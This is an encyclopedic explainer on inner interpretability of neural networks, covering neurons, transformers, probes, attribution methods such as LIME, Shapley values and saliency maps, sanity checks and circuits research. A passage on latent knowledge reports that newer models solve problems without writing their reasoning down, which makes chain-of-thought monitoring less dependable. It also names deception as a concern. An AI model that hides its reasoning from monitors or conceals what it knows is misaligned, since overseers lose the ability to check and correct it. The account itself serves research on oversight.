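# Inner interpretability, the reverse-engineering of trained neural networks

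## What inner interpretability studies and what it is for

Inner interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots, image classifiers and most other current AI systems. The people who run a network can see every number in it and every intermediate result, but they learn very little from this alone, because a large language model contains billions of unlabelled numbers that no engineer chose by hand. Researchers try to find out what the parts of a network respond to, how they connect, and how together they produce the behaviour that users see.

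### How a trained network computes

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. Neurons sit in layers, and each one calculates a single number, its activation, from the activations of the layer before. It multiplies each incoming activation by a weight, which sets how strongly the earlier neuron affects this one, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple function. In a common version, ReLU, that function turns negative totals into zero. With incoming activations x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b, the activation is

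a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Suppose a neuron has a weight of 2 from an earlier neuron that responds to wheels, 1 from one that responds to windows and −3 from one that responds to fur, with a bias b of −2. A picture with wheels and windows (activation 1 each) and no fur gives 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, so the neuron fires. A dog at a house window gives 1 − 3 − 2 = −4, which becomes 0, so the neuron works as a crude car detector. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found a real car detector in the image classifier InceptionV1. It also combines wheel and window detectors, but has far more than three inputs.

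The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input. The weights start out random. The training program feeds in an example, compares the output with the correct one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Engineers choose the network's layout, the data and the correction procedure, but not the method by which the finished network solves its task, and often they could not describe that method. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, borrows a phrase from his co-founder Chris Olah to describe this, saying that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". In an ordinary video game, by contrast, a character speaks a line because a programmer put it there.

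Nearly all large language models are transformers, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out how one works. The model cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vector then passes through a series of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information from one token's position to another's, and a layer of ordinary neurons, which works on each position separately. No layer replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result, so that after n layers

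xₙ = x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₂(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ₋₁)

where x₀ is the token's starting vector and fₖ is what layer k computes (in an attention layer, partly from the vectors of earlier tokens). This running sum is the residual stream. Layers communicate only through it, and whatever one layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it. At the end the model converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

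Elhage and colleagues start with the smallest case, a transformer with no layers. It predicts the next token from the current token alone, so the best it can learn is a table of which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Anyone could read that table directly from the weights. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers, and the same table remains as only one term in a very large sum.

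### The 2022 definition

The usual definition of the field comes from *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 works by Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022). They define an interpretability method as any process that characterises an AI system's computations in terms humans can understand. Inner interpretability covers the methods that deal with a network's internal structures and representations, rather than with the data, the inputs, the outputs or the model as a whole. This excludes black-box testing, which only compares inputs with outputs, methods that score how much each pixel or word of the input contributed to the result, and systems that rely on hand-written symbolic rules. Räuker and colleagues do not rank these approaches lower, and say that many have major advantages for safety. They focused on inner methods because interest in them was high and because they suit certain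 tasks, such as altering a network by hand or detecting knowledge that the network does not show.

The boundary of inner interpretability is somewhat unclear. The survey includes a standard method for estimating how much the output would change if some value changed slightly, but only when the method is applied to internal neurons rather than input pixels. It also includes models that explain their own answers in words, though a stricter reader might classify those explanations as outputs.

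A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle. It may correspond to a single neuron or to a *direction*, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. Under the *superposition* hypothesis, a layer represents more features than it has neurons. A *circuit* is a set of features, together with the weights between them, that carries out an identifiable computation. In Amodei's example, a language model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with a "capital" feature activates "Austin".

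A *probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations. To test whether a language model represents the grammatical number of a noun, the researcher runs sentences with singular and plural nouns through the model, records the activations at some layer, and trains the probe to tell the two groups apart from those activations alone. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but Räuker and colleagues point out that the model may not use it.

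An *intervention* changes an internal activation to show what depends on it. Ablation removes the activation. If one neuron in a classifier is the only dog detector, removing its activation should make the classifier worse at recognizing dogs. Patching replaces the activation with one from a different input. Researchers can also strengthen a feature. When Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models, the model kept mentioning the bridge in conversations about other things.

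### A map of the methods

Räuker and colleagues sort methods by the part of the network they help explain, and then by whether they act during or after training. The parts are weights, neurons, subnetworks (groups of connected neurons) and latent representations (a layer's activations taken as one vector). The table gives one example for each combination.

| Part | During training | After training |
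|---|---|---|
| Weights | Update some weights more for one task and other weights for another, so that they specialise | Mask as many weights as possible while keeping performance on one kind of data; the weights that remain are the ones this subtask needs |
| Neurons | Add new neurons when a new task arrives, so that old and new tasks do not have to share | Search a dataset for the images that excite a neuron most |
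| Subnetworks | Build the network in separate branches and study what each branch comes to process | Trace a circuit, such as the one that assembles curve detectors from simpler line and curve detectors |
| Latent representations | Train one layer so that its neurons line up with concepts people chose in advance | Train a probe on a layer's activations |

This scheme puts the part first because an engineer with a goal cares more about how a technique acts on the network than about when. The middle column is weaker than it looks. Its first two entries come from work on continual learning, which tries to teach a network new tasks without it forgetting old ones, and Räuker and colleagues concede that this research had not emphasized interpretability. Methods that act during training also have to produce a network people would want to use. Capsule networks, which give each feature its own group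 of neurons, did very well on handwritten digits, but by 2022 they had not become competitive on anything harder than a standard set of small photographs. Methods applied after training avoid this problem because they take the network as it is.

Engineers can often delete most of a network's weights with little or no loss of performance, so a researcher who tries to explain a given weight may be explaining something that does not matter. The same is true of some neurons.

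### Two names for overlapping work

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, narrowed the term "inner interpretability" to work that explains how a network's inner mechanisms give rise to its capabilities. A mechanism, in the sense they take from the philosophy of science, consists of parts, the activities of those parts, and the organisation through which they jointly cause the thing being explained. By that standard, a successful probe explains little, and locating a neuron whose removal damages some behaviour is not enough if nobody can say what operation the neuron performs. Many of the methods on the 2022 map then seem to be tools for gathering evidence for explanations that have yet to be worked out.

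The term "mechanistic interpretability" is older and better known than "inner interpretability", and its meaning has shifted more. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces it to Olah, who first used it publicly in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers that began in March 2020. At that time, machine learning mostly meant image classification, and interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered to a decision. Olah wanted a term that would distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps. After several of the researchers had moved to Anthropic, Elhage and colleagues were the first to define the term explicitly, as reverse-engineering the detailed computations of a transformer, much as a programmer might try to turn a compiled program back into readable source code. Räuker and colleagues treat this as one especially ambitious direction within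 inner interpretability.

Saphra and Wiegreffe identify four current senses of "mechanistic" interpretability. The strictest covers only research that finds causal mechanisms inside the network that lead from input to output. A broader technical sense covers any description of a model's activations or weights, which is close to the 2022 survey's definition of inner interpretability. The other two senses refer to groups of researchers. One covers any work by the community that formed around circuits research, many of whose members joined because they worried about AI risk. The other covers all interpretability research, especially on language models.

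The social senses grew out of a split between two research communities. Researchers in natural language processing had been publishing analyses of the insides of language models since 2016, and had a popular workshop on the subject from 2018. When the circuits researchers turned from images to language in 2021, they did not engage with this field. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, forums and chat servers, where the older community often did not see them. When the two groups did meet, there were complaints about reinvented methods. Attempts to separate the two kinds of work by method did not work well. For example, a popular 2022 guide classed activation patching as mechanistic but excluded the paper it credited with the technique.

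Many language researchers have since adopted the label, which attracts students and grants. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives a similar account of two communities but concludes that academia has not broadly taken up the word "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe document their case in more detail, though for language researchers in particular. Vilas and colleagues use "mechanistic interpretability" to mean the bottom-up approach, which starts from a network's smallest elements without a prior theory. They warn that the name misleads because top-down research studies mechanisms too. Because usage varies, readers have to look at what the researchers did to know what the term means in a given paper.

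### What people want from it

Räuker and colleagues' first aim for inner interpretability is to find flaws that tests miss. A network can score well on a test set for bad reasons, or still fail on inputs that only turn up in use. Test sets can even reward an undesirable solution, such as one that exploits a bias in the data. Someone who can look inside the network can search for problems without knowing beforehand what form they take. A partial account of the network is enough for this, because one real flaw is worth finding even if the rest of the network remains obscure. Showing that no flaws remain is much harder. Amodei hopes for a kind of brain scan that would very probably catch a wide range of problems, and also that interpretability might let developers block all jailbreaks, the prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. Blocking all of them would require something close to a complete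 account of the network.

Fixing bugs needs less coverage but more precision. An engineer who wants to remove a false belief or a harmful association can ignore most of the network, provided the account of the relevant mechanism is right. Vilas and colleagues cite a cautionary example from research on how GPT models recall facts. Finding the layers that carry a fact did not guarantee that intervening on those layers would edit it. The researchers knew which layers were involved but had no step-by-step account of how the model produced its answer.

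Another purpose is accountability. Räuker and colleagues argue that when a deployed system fails or someone misuses it, one must characterise its behaviour properly before assigning responsibility. Amodei adds a commercial motive, because the law requires explainable decisions in mortgage assessment and some other fields, which prevents the use of opaque systems. Accurate explanations of individual decisions would be enough in these fields.

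A partial account of a network can help predict how it will behave on familiar kinds of input. But Räuker and colleagues caution that an interpretation is valid only for the range of data on which it has been tested, and the situations people most want to predict are often new. Predicting behavior in new situations would ideally rely on a description that holds in every context. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still call it "an ambitious hope" to read a network as one reads a computer program, and their study uses a single-layer transformer.

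Much of the safety interest in inner interpretability concerns hidden knowledge. A language model may repeat the misconception that bats are blind while representing internally that it is false. Räuker and colleagues use the term latent knowledge for what a system "knows" but shows no sign of knowing. They consider it a possible source of deception, which by definition nobody can establish from the system's behaviour in use alone. Developers have so far relied heavily on reading the reasoning that models write before answering. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that this is becoming less dependable: Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A partial account of a model's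 internals is enough to build a detector for one specific kind of concealed thought, but ruling out concealment altogether would require a far more complete one.

Some researchers want to learn about a task from the network that performs it, an aim called "microscope AI". If a system performs a task better than any person, its internals may contain knowledge of the task that people lack. Olah and colleagues give a small example from InceptionV1, in which some neurons respond when one side of their field of view has fine detail and the other side is smooth. These neurons seem to help the network find the edges of objects against a blurred background, and the researchers had not thought of such a feature before they found it. A single discovery like this can be useful by itself, but extracting a whole method that people could check and reuse would require a thorough account of how the network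 does the task.

Researchers are also motivated by curiosity and by what Saphra and Wiegreffe describe as a belief that people should understand the tools they use. Vilas and colleagues mention more efficient models and better architectures as further benefits. Räuker and colleagues, who judged the field's research up to 2022 largely unproductive, see a danger in these improvements, because basic insights could speed up risky capabilities faster than people learn to oversee them.

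The companies that pay for much of this research now have to decide how complete an account to aim for. Amodei wrote in April 2025 that interpretability was not "an all-or-nothing matter", because each advance makes it easier to diagnose a model's problems. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Neel Nanda and six others, reported that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could help to solve directly. A year later Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, and it now gives priority to work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to eighteen months.

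## How it differs from earlier methods of explaining AI decisions

Most earlier work on explaining AI decisions was narrower in scope than inner interpretability. It aimed to explain why a model gave a particular output for a particular input. Attribution methods do this by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to the output. This is the right kind of explanation for many people who need one.

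### The case for explaining one decision at a time

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces an attribution method called LIME with the example of a doctor deciding whether to believe software that suggests a patient has flu. LIME lists the symptoms behind the prediction and gives each a weight. Sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The doctor can use medical knowledge to judge whether these are good reasons. A map of the model's circuits would take much longer to read, and most of it would be irrelevant to this patient. A refused loan applicant wants to know which entries on the form led to the refusal. A regulator who inspects many lenders needs comparable answers from all of them, whatever software each one runs.

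LIME suits these people because it treats the model as a black box. Anyone who can run the model on new inputs can use LIME, whether or not the model is a neural network. It also takes little computation. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction by a collection of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction by Google's Inception image classifier took about ten minutes.

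Explanations of single decisions can also expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of held-out posts right. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the same subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%. A second classifier, trained after the researchers had removed many such words, did worse on held-out posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). Test accuracy alone would have favored the first classifier, but most crowd workers with no background in machine learning correctly chose the second after reading a few explanations.

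In another experiment they deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students. Ten of the students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing the explanations, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Attribution works best on flaws like this one, which a person can recognise at a glance in a single picture.

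### Gradients, LIME and Shapley values

The simplest attribution method for neural networks uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to make saliency maps of images. If S(x) is the network's score for a class, the map is

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

A single backward pass through the network, the same computation that training uses, gives the value for every pixel. But the gradient measures sensitivity to small changes, which can differ from contribution. If a score has already levelled off near its maximum, the gradient may be close to zero even at the pixels that decided the matter. One remedy is to multiply each gradient by the value of the input, a method called gradient times input. Another is integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline x̄,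 such as a black image, to the real input:

E(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

LIME needs no gradients. It makes many copies of the input with random parts missing (words in a text, or patches of an image), runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple model g to the results. It looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the model under study, z is an altered copy of the input, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which parts the copy keeps. The weight π(z) is larger for copies close to the original, and Ω(g) penalises complexity. Usually g is a weighted sum over a handful of parts, and its weights are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot explain everything, such as why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", because no list of present and absent patches will capture the reason. They consider LIME fairly robust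 to the randomness of its samples, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists the sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. In attribution the players are the features of the input and the payout is the prediction. With M features, feature i receives

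φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum is over every set S of features that excludes i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. In effect, the method reveals the features one at a time, measures how much the prediction changes when feature i is revealed, and averages that change over all possible orders.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that among methods that split a prediction into a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The scores plus a base value must equal the prediction, and a missing feature must score zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score must not fall. LIME also splits predictions this way, but its usual weights break at least one condition. Lundberg and Lee worked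 out weights that make a LIME-style fit produce Shapley values, and called the result Kernel SHAP. An exact calculation for M features must cover 2ᴹ sets, over a billion for 30 features, so in practice programs rely on samples.

The theorem specifies how to divide the payout but not what v(S) should be. Most models cannot accept an input with a feature missing, so somebody has to choose a substitute, such as an average value or a guess based on the remaining features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out that these choices give different Shapley values unless the features are independent.

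### What the scores leave out

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons shows what attribution can miss:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

At the input (3, 1) the first neuron's activation is 2 and the second's is 0, so the output is 2. The gradient is (1, −1), and gradient times input gives the scores (3, −1). At (1, 3) the output is again 2, but now the second neuron is active. The gradient is (−1, 1) and the scores are (−1, 3).

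Each pair of scores is correct locally. Near (3, 1), raising x₁ raises the output and raising x₂ lowers it. But comparing the two explanations shows only that x₁ counted in favour in one case and against in the other. This happens because one hidden neuron measures how far x₁ exceeds x₂, the other measures how far x₂ exceeds x₁, and the output is their sum. The network therefore computes the absolute difference |x₁ − x₂|, and this description holds for every input, including untested ones.

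With only two inputs, an analyst could guess the rule from enough scores, or from the outputs alone, but would still not know how the network computes it. The formula 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) produces the same outputs with one hidden neuron instead of two. Many attribution researchers want models with identical behaviour to receive identical scores, a property called implementation invariance. This makes sense for the loan applicant, who doesn't care how the lender's software does its arithmetic. But a method with this property cannot distinguish between two mechanisms that give the same outputs.

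Attribution methods also disagree about this tiny network. At (3, 1), Shapley values with absent inputs set to zero are (2, 0), which gives x₂ no credit or blame. Integrated gradients gives (3, −1) with a baseline of (0, 0) and (2, 0) with a baseline of (1, 1), although the network's output is zero at both baselines. These methods compare the input with different alternatives, so their answers differ without any of them being wrong.

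### The sanity checks

Nobody knows the correct scores for a real image classifier, and researchers often judged saliency maps by whether they looked right. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed how misleading this could be. They reasoned that if a map reflects what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map.

They took Inception v3, a network trained to classify photographs, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, working from the output back to the input. At each step they recomputed the maps and measured their similarity to the originals. They also randomised single layers on their own, and repeated the tests on smaller networks that classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In a separate test they shuffled the training labels, so that a network could only memorise them, and compared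 its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

The plain gradient changed substantially, and so did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to score regions of the image. Guided backpropagation, which produces cleaner-looking pictures by setting negative gradient values to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass, barely changed even when every weight was random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the outputs of GradCAM and guided backpropagation, also failed.

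With integrated gradients and gradient times input, a bird's outline stayed visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, but the signs of the scores lost any relation to the originals almost at once. Both methods multiply the gradient by the input, so the picture's structure appears in the result whatever the gradient is.

Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps from the failing methods closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that involves no trained model. Edges often fall on the object that matters, so a viewer who sees the outline of a bird can easily take it as evidence that the network recognised the bird.

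Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images had confounded the result. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a good map will highlight it whether the network is trained or random. They built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from the espresso's group. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for a random one, so the method does respond to training, at least on these tasks. Their evidence is mostly example maps judged by eye, though unlike in most such cases, the experimenters knew what a correct map should look like.

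Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to the test itself. Randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, nothing above them can respond to it either, so an accurate map should give the lake low scores both before and after randomisation. A map of pure noise changes completely and so does very well on the test. Binder and colleagues also blurred parts of each image to see whether the highly scored regions mattered most to the output. Guided backpropagation did much better than the plain gradient on this measure, the reverse of their ranking in the sanity checks. They also cite work in which integrated gradients passes the original test once the comparison keeps the signs of the scores.

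Neither reply disputes that a map should depend on the model, but they make it hard to use the randomisation test to rank methods or to reject one outright. The warning against judging maps by their looks still stands. Researchers still run the test, but more cautiously. For example, *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies it to a new family of attribution methods as a complementary check and acknowledges the test's shortcomings.

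### From outputs to internals

Saliency maps developed alongside the study of networks' internals. The 2013 paper that presented gradient saliency maps also included artificial images generated to represent what a network had learned about a whole class. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, displayed the patterns that excited units at each layer, and also covered parts of pictures to see how the output changed. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, compare attribution methods, such as saliency maps, to behaviourism, which studied stimulus and response without reference to mental states. They say attribution attracted more attention at first because most deep learning systems were classifiers, and people wanted to know why a classifier had chosen a particular label.

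Feature visualisation generates an image for a single neuron. A program starts from some image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels in whatever direction raises the neuron's activation a(x), so that it approaches

x* = argmax a(x)

In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes a neuron in InceptionV1 that fires for photographs of dogs. The photographs alone could not show whether it responded to the whole head, the snout or a kind of fur found only on heads. An image generated to activate the neuron combined snout, eyes and fur in roughly the arrangement of a head, which suggested that it responded to the whole head.

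Network dissection looks for meaningful neurons more systematically, by running a network on images in which people have labelled visual concepts and checking which neurons respond to each concept. The concept vector method does not require each concept to have its own neuron. To find a direction for stripes, a researcher trains a linear probe on a layer's activations to separate striped images from others, and uses the vector v perpendicular to the probe's boundary to represent stripes. If g is the gradient of the "zebra" score with respect to those activations, the product g · v estimates how much the score would rise if the layer represented more stripes.

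Language researchers relied more on probes. They compared probes for different linguistic properties across the layers of the language model BERT and argued that the model recognises surface features first, then syntax, then meaning. However, a probe's accuracy can be misleading.

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) combined attribution with feature visualisation. They thought pixels were a poor unit for explanations, because a pixel's meaning depends heavily on its neighbours and is far removed from an idea like "Labrador retriever". They therefore attributed the network's output to detectors in its hidden layers and labelled each detector with its visualisation. A user could then see that a floppy-ear detector had contributed to "Labrador retriever", and which detectors in earlier layers had contributed to the floppy-ear detector.

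The absolute-difference network illustrates the advantage. Its output is the sum of its two hidden neurons, so their scores are unambiguous. At (3, 1) the neuron for "x₁ exceeds x₂" gets 2 and the other gets 0. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* makes the same point about adjacent layers, where the relationship is close to linear and attribution is reliable. The researchers were less sure about attribution across many layers, and suspected that none of the existing methods was quite right. They also found that even a single image involved too many detectors for a person to go through.

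These displays still mostly explained one image at a time. In the 2020 talk, Olah asked whether people could reverse-engineer neural networks, and said that "this generally isn't what interpretability research aims to do". He compared an unexplained network to a program whose variables have all lost their definitions. A weight means little until someone knows what the neurons at both ends respond to. Once they know, the weights describe how the network works on any image, as they do for the two hidden neurons used to compute the absolute difference.

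### How much of a break it was

Olah's remark fairly described image research in 2020, but it fits language research less well. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that circuits research was new in computer vision, but they argue that in language its goals and methods directly continued existing work. Between 2017 and 2020, language researchers linked individual neurons to sentiment, syntax and bias, and many checked their findings by intervention. Two groups applied activation patching to neural networks in 2020, two years before the paper that newcomers often credit for the method. Language researchers had also met their own version of the sanity-check problem, because badly controlled probes often seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones.

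*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the history back to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks could learn neurons that encode interpretable features. In the 1990s, researchers converted recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, into finite-state automata, which move between a fixed set of states according to explicit rules. This is perhaps the best precedent for reverse-engineering, because the result was an algorithm that a person could write down. Barez and colleagues draw these connections in retrospect, and acknowledge that the early work predates the term "mechanistic interpretability".

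The case that inner interpretability continues earlier work is therefore strong for its methods but weaker for its aims. Researchers can find a neuron that tracks sentiment without explaining how the network computes sentiment or uses the result. Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves credit the circuits researchers with one advance in work on language models, which was to explain how pairs of attention heads work together to continue a repeated sequence. Earlier work had described what individual heads do.

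### Attribution in 2025 and 2026

Attribution is still one of the main ways to explain complex models, but the theoretical case for it has weakened. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). They also cite a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements together. Adversaries can manipulate attribution scores almost at will while hardly changing the prediction. This problem is worst for regulators, because a lender under inspection may have a motive to manipulate the scores.

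Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and offer a ten-item checklist so that researchers at least state theirs. They also warn against reading the scores as causes. An applicant whose income received a large negative score cannot infer that a higher income would have secured the loan. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further and argues that for high-stakes decisions people should use models simple enough to understand directly.

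Researchers now also use the mathematics of attribution inside networks. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that gradient attribution has become a standard tool of the mechanistic researchers who had set out to do something different. One reason is that it takes less computation. Patching thousands of components one at a time takes thousands of runs, while a single backward pass estimates the effect of patching each of them. If patching would change an activation from a to a′, the estimated effect on the output y is (a′ − a) × ∂y/∂a.

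The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), uses gradients to read a language model's middle layers. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives the formula. For layer ℓ, the lens is the average

J = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

where h_ℓ,t is the activation vector at position t, h_final,t′ is the final vector at the same or a later position t′, and the average runs over many prompts and positions. Multiplying a middle-layer activation by J gives an estimate of its effect on the final layer. The model's own output step then turns this into a ranked list of words that the model is inclined to say. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, describe the lens as a first-order approximation, meaning that it treats everything between the two layers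 as linear. A saliency map makes the same simplification between the pixels and the output.

Unlike a saliency map, the lens averages over many inputs. *U-Space* (2026) explains that this captures the model's general disposition to express a concept rather than the concept's role in one prompt. Averaging can also hide an input's effect. In the absolute-difference network, the gradient is (1, −1) when x₁ is larger and (−1, 1) when x₂ is larger. If both cases are equally common, the average is (0, 0), as though neither input mattered. In a language model, effects that change sign from one context to another would cancel in the same way.

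*U-Space* also describes a variant called the R-lens, which modifies the backward pass to limit the build-up of errors and gives cleaner readings of early layers. Guided backpropagation also modified the backward pass and produced cleaner pictures. The readability of the R-lens's output is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy. Researchers can check its accuracy by changing the activations and seeing whether the model's words change as predicted.

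## The case for reverse-engineering a network from its smallest parts

In the small network that computes an absolute difference, anyone who knows what the two hidden neurons measure can read the whole method from the weights. Olah and his collaborators wanted to do the same with networks of many thousands or millions of neurons. They start with single features and the weights between them, and try to explain these parts before asking questions about the whole model. This is an indirect way to find out whether a chatbot will lie, but they justify it partly by comparison with ordinary software and partly by experience of how easily people fool themselves about networks.

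### A network as a compiled program

A compiler turns a programmer's source code into a binary, a long series of machine instructions without names or comments. People who have only the binary can still work out what the program does, though it takes patience. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah matches the parts of this task with those of a neural network.

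| Ordinary software | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary | Weights |
| Processor or virtual machine that runs the binary | Architecture |
| Contents of memory while the program runs | Activations |
| Variable, or location in memory | Feature, carried by a neuron or a direction |

The comparison helps Olah with a problem in explaining any large network, which is the number of possible inputs. An 8-by-8-pixel picture in pure black and white has 2⁶⁴ versions, about 18 quintillion, and every further pixel doubles that, so nobody can learn what a network does by checking every input. Researchers can limit themselves to toy networks with very few inputs, or to a network's behavior around one input, as saliency maps do. Considering only realistic pictures doesn't help much, because almost any object could enter a photograph from any side.

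Someone reverse-engineering an operating system has the same problem but can get around it, because the code is a finite description that covers every input, and a network's weights are too. A network that reads those 64 pixels with ten hidden neurons has only 640 weights in its first layer. The largest language models had hundreds of billions of weights when Olah wrote, and he expected the work to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program and to yield no short explanation.

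An analyst can't understand a program's instructions without knowing what the variables represent. The line y = x + 5 has many possible meanings, but if x is the date of an invoice and y is the date when payment is due, it gives the customer five days to pay. A binary contains no variable names and doesn't mark where one variable ends and the next begins, since memory is one long row of bits. The analyst has to decide which bits belong together before working out what each group represents. Similarly, a layer of 1,000 neurons produces 1,000 numbers at once, and unless the analyst can divide them into parts that make sense separately, there are again too many combinations to examine.

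Olah considers the search for interpretable variables arguably the central task, ahead of the search for modules, because a program whose memory does not divide into coherent variables is far harder to follow than one written as a single giant function. Most networks cannot be understood without finding such variables, but there are exceptions. Researchers can describe transformers that have only attention layers in terms of their input and output tokens, because so much of the computation is linear.

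Ordinary computer memory tends to have a convenient layout, with most bytes holding one thing, because processors operate on whole bytes. Olah thinks functions like ReLU have a similar effect in networks, because they act on each neuron separately and so make it useful for a feature to have its own neuron. But some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider individually.

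Features are also hard to define. If any function of the input counts, "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car". If only properties that people can put into words count, the definition excludes anything a network has discovered that people have not. Olah prefers to define features as the independent units into which a network's representation divides, or as the properties that would each have their own neuron if the network had enough neurons. These definitions describe what researchers hope to find, but don't give them a way to test whether they have found it.

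A more basic difference is that a compiled program had variables before the compiler removed their names, whereas nobody wrote the network, so it may have no tidy set of variables to recover. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### The claims of *Zoom In*

Olah and colleagues had already proposed an answer in March 2020. They claimed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions, that the weights between features form circuits, and that people can rigorously study and understand both. They also claimed universality, meaning that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They called all of these claims speculative. They were following the example of the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two survive in modern biology, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues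 thought a strong claim was worth stating clearly even if it might fail in the same way.

Many researchers doubted that networks contain meaningful features. Some studies suggested that image classifiers depend mainly on texture or on patterns too faint for people to notice, and that researchers had misread the neurons that seemed meaningful. The field had no agreed way to settle this. Researchers from machine learning wanted benchmarks for interpretability methods, and those from human-computer interaction wanted user studies. Both mostly measure whether an explanation is useful, and a false explanation can be useful or popular.

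Olah and colleagues proposed studying a network as a biologist studies an organism, and making claims about it that observation could prove wrong. True and precise claims about a whole network's behaviour are very hard to make, so the claims would have to be about small parts of it. From an account of a circuit, researchers can predict what will change if they edit its weights, and if the circuit is small enough, they can check the prediction mathematically.

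One of their examples is how InceptionV1 detects dog heads. Over three layers, it processes heads that face left and heads that face right along separate, mirrored paths. The two paths inhibit each other, and then both feed neurons that respond to a head facing either way. In his 2020 talk, Olah reported that removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals that faced right. If the network had relied on something cruder, such as a neuron that responds to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout, removing a detector for one direction would have mattered little.

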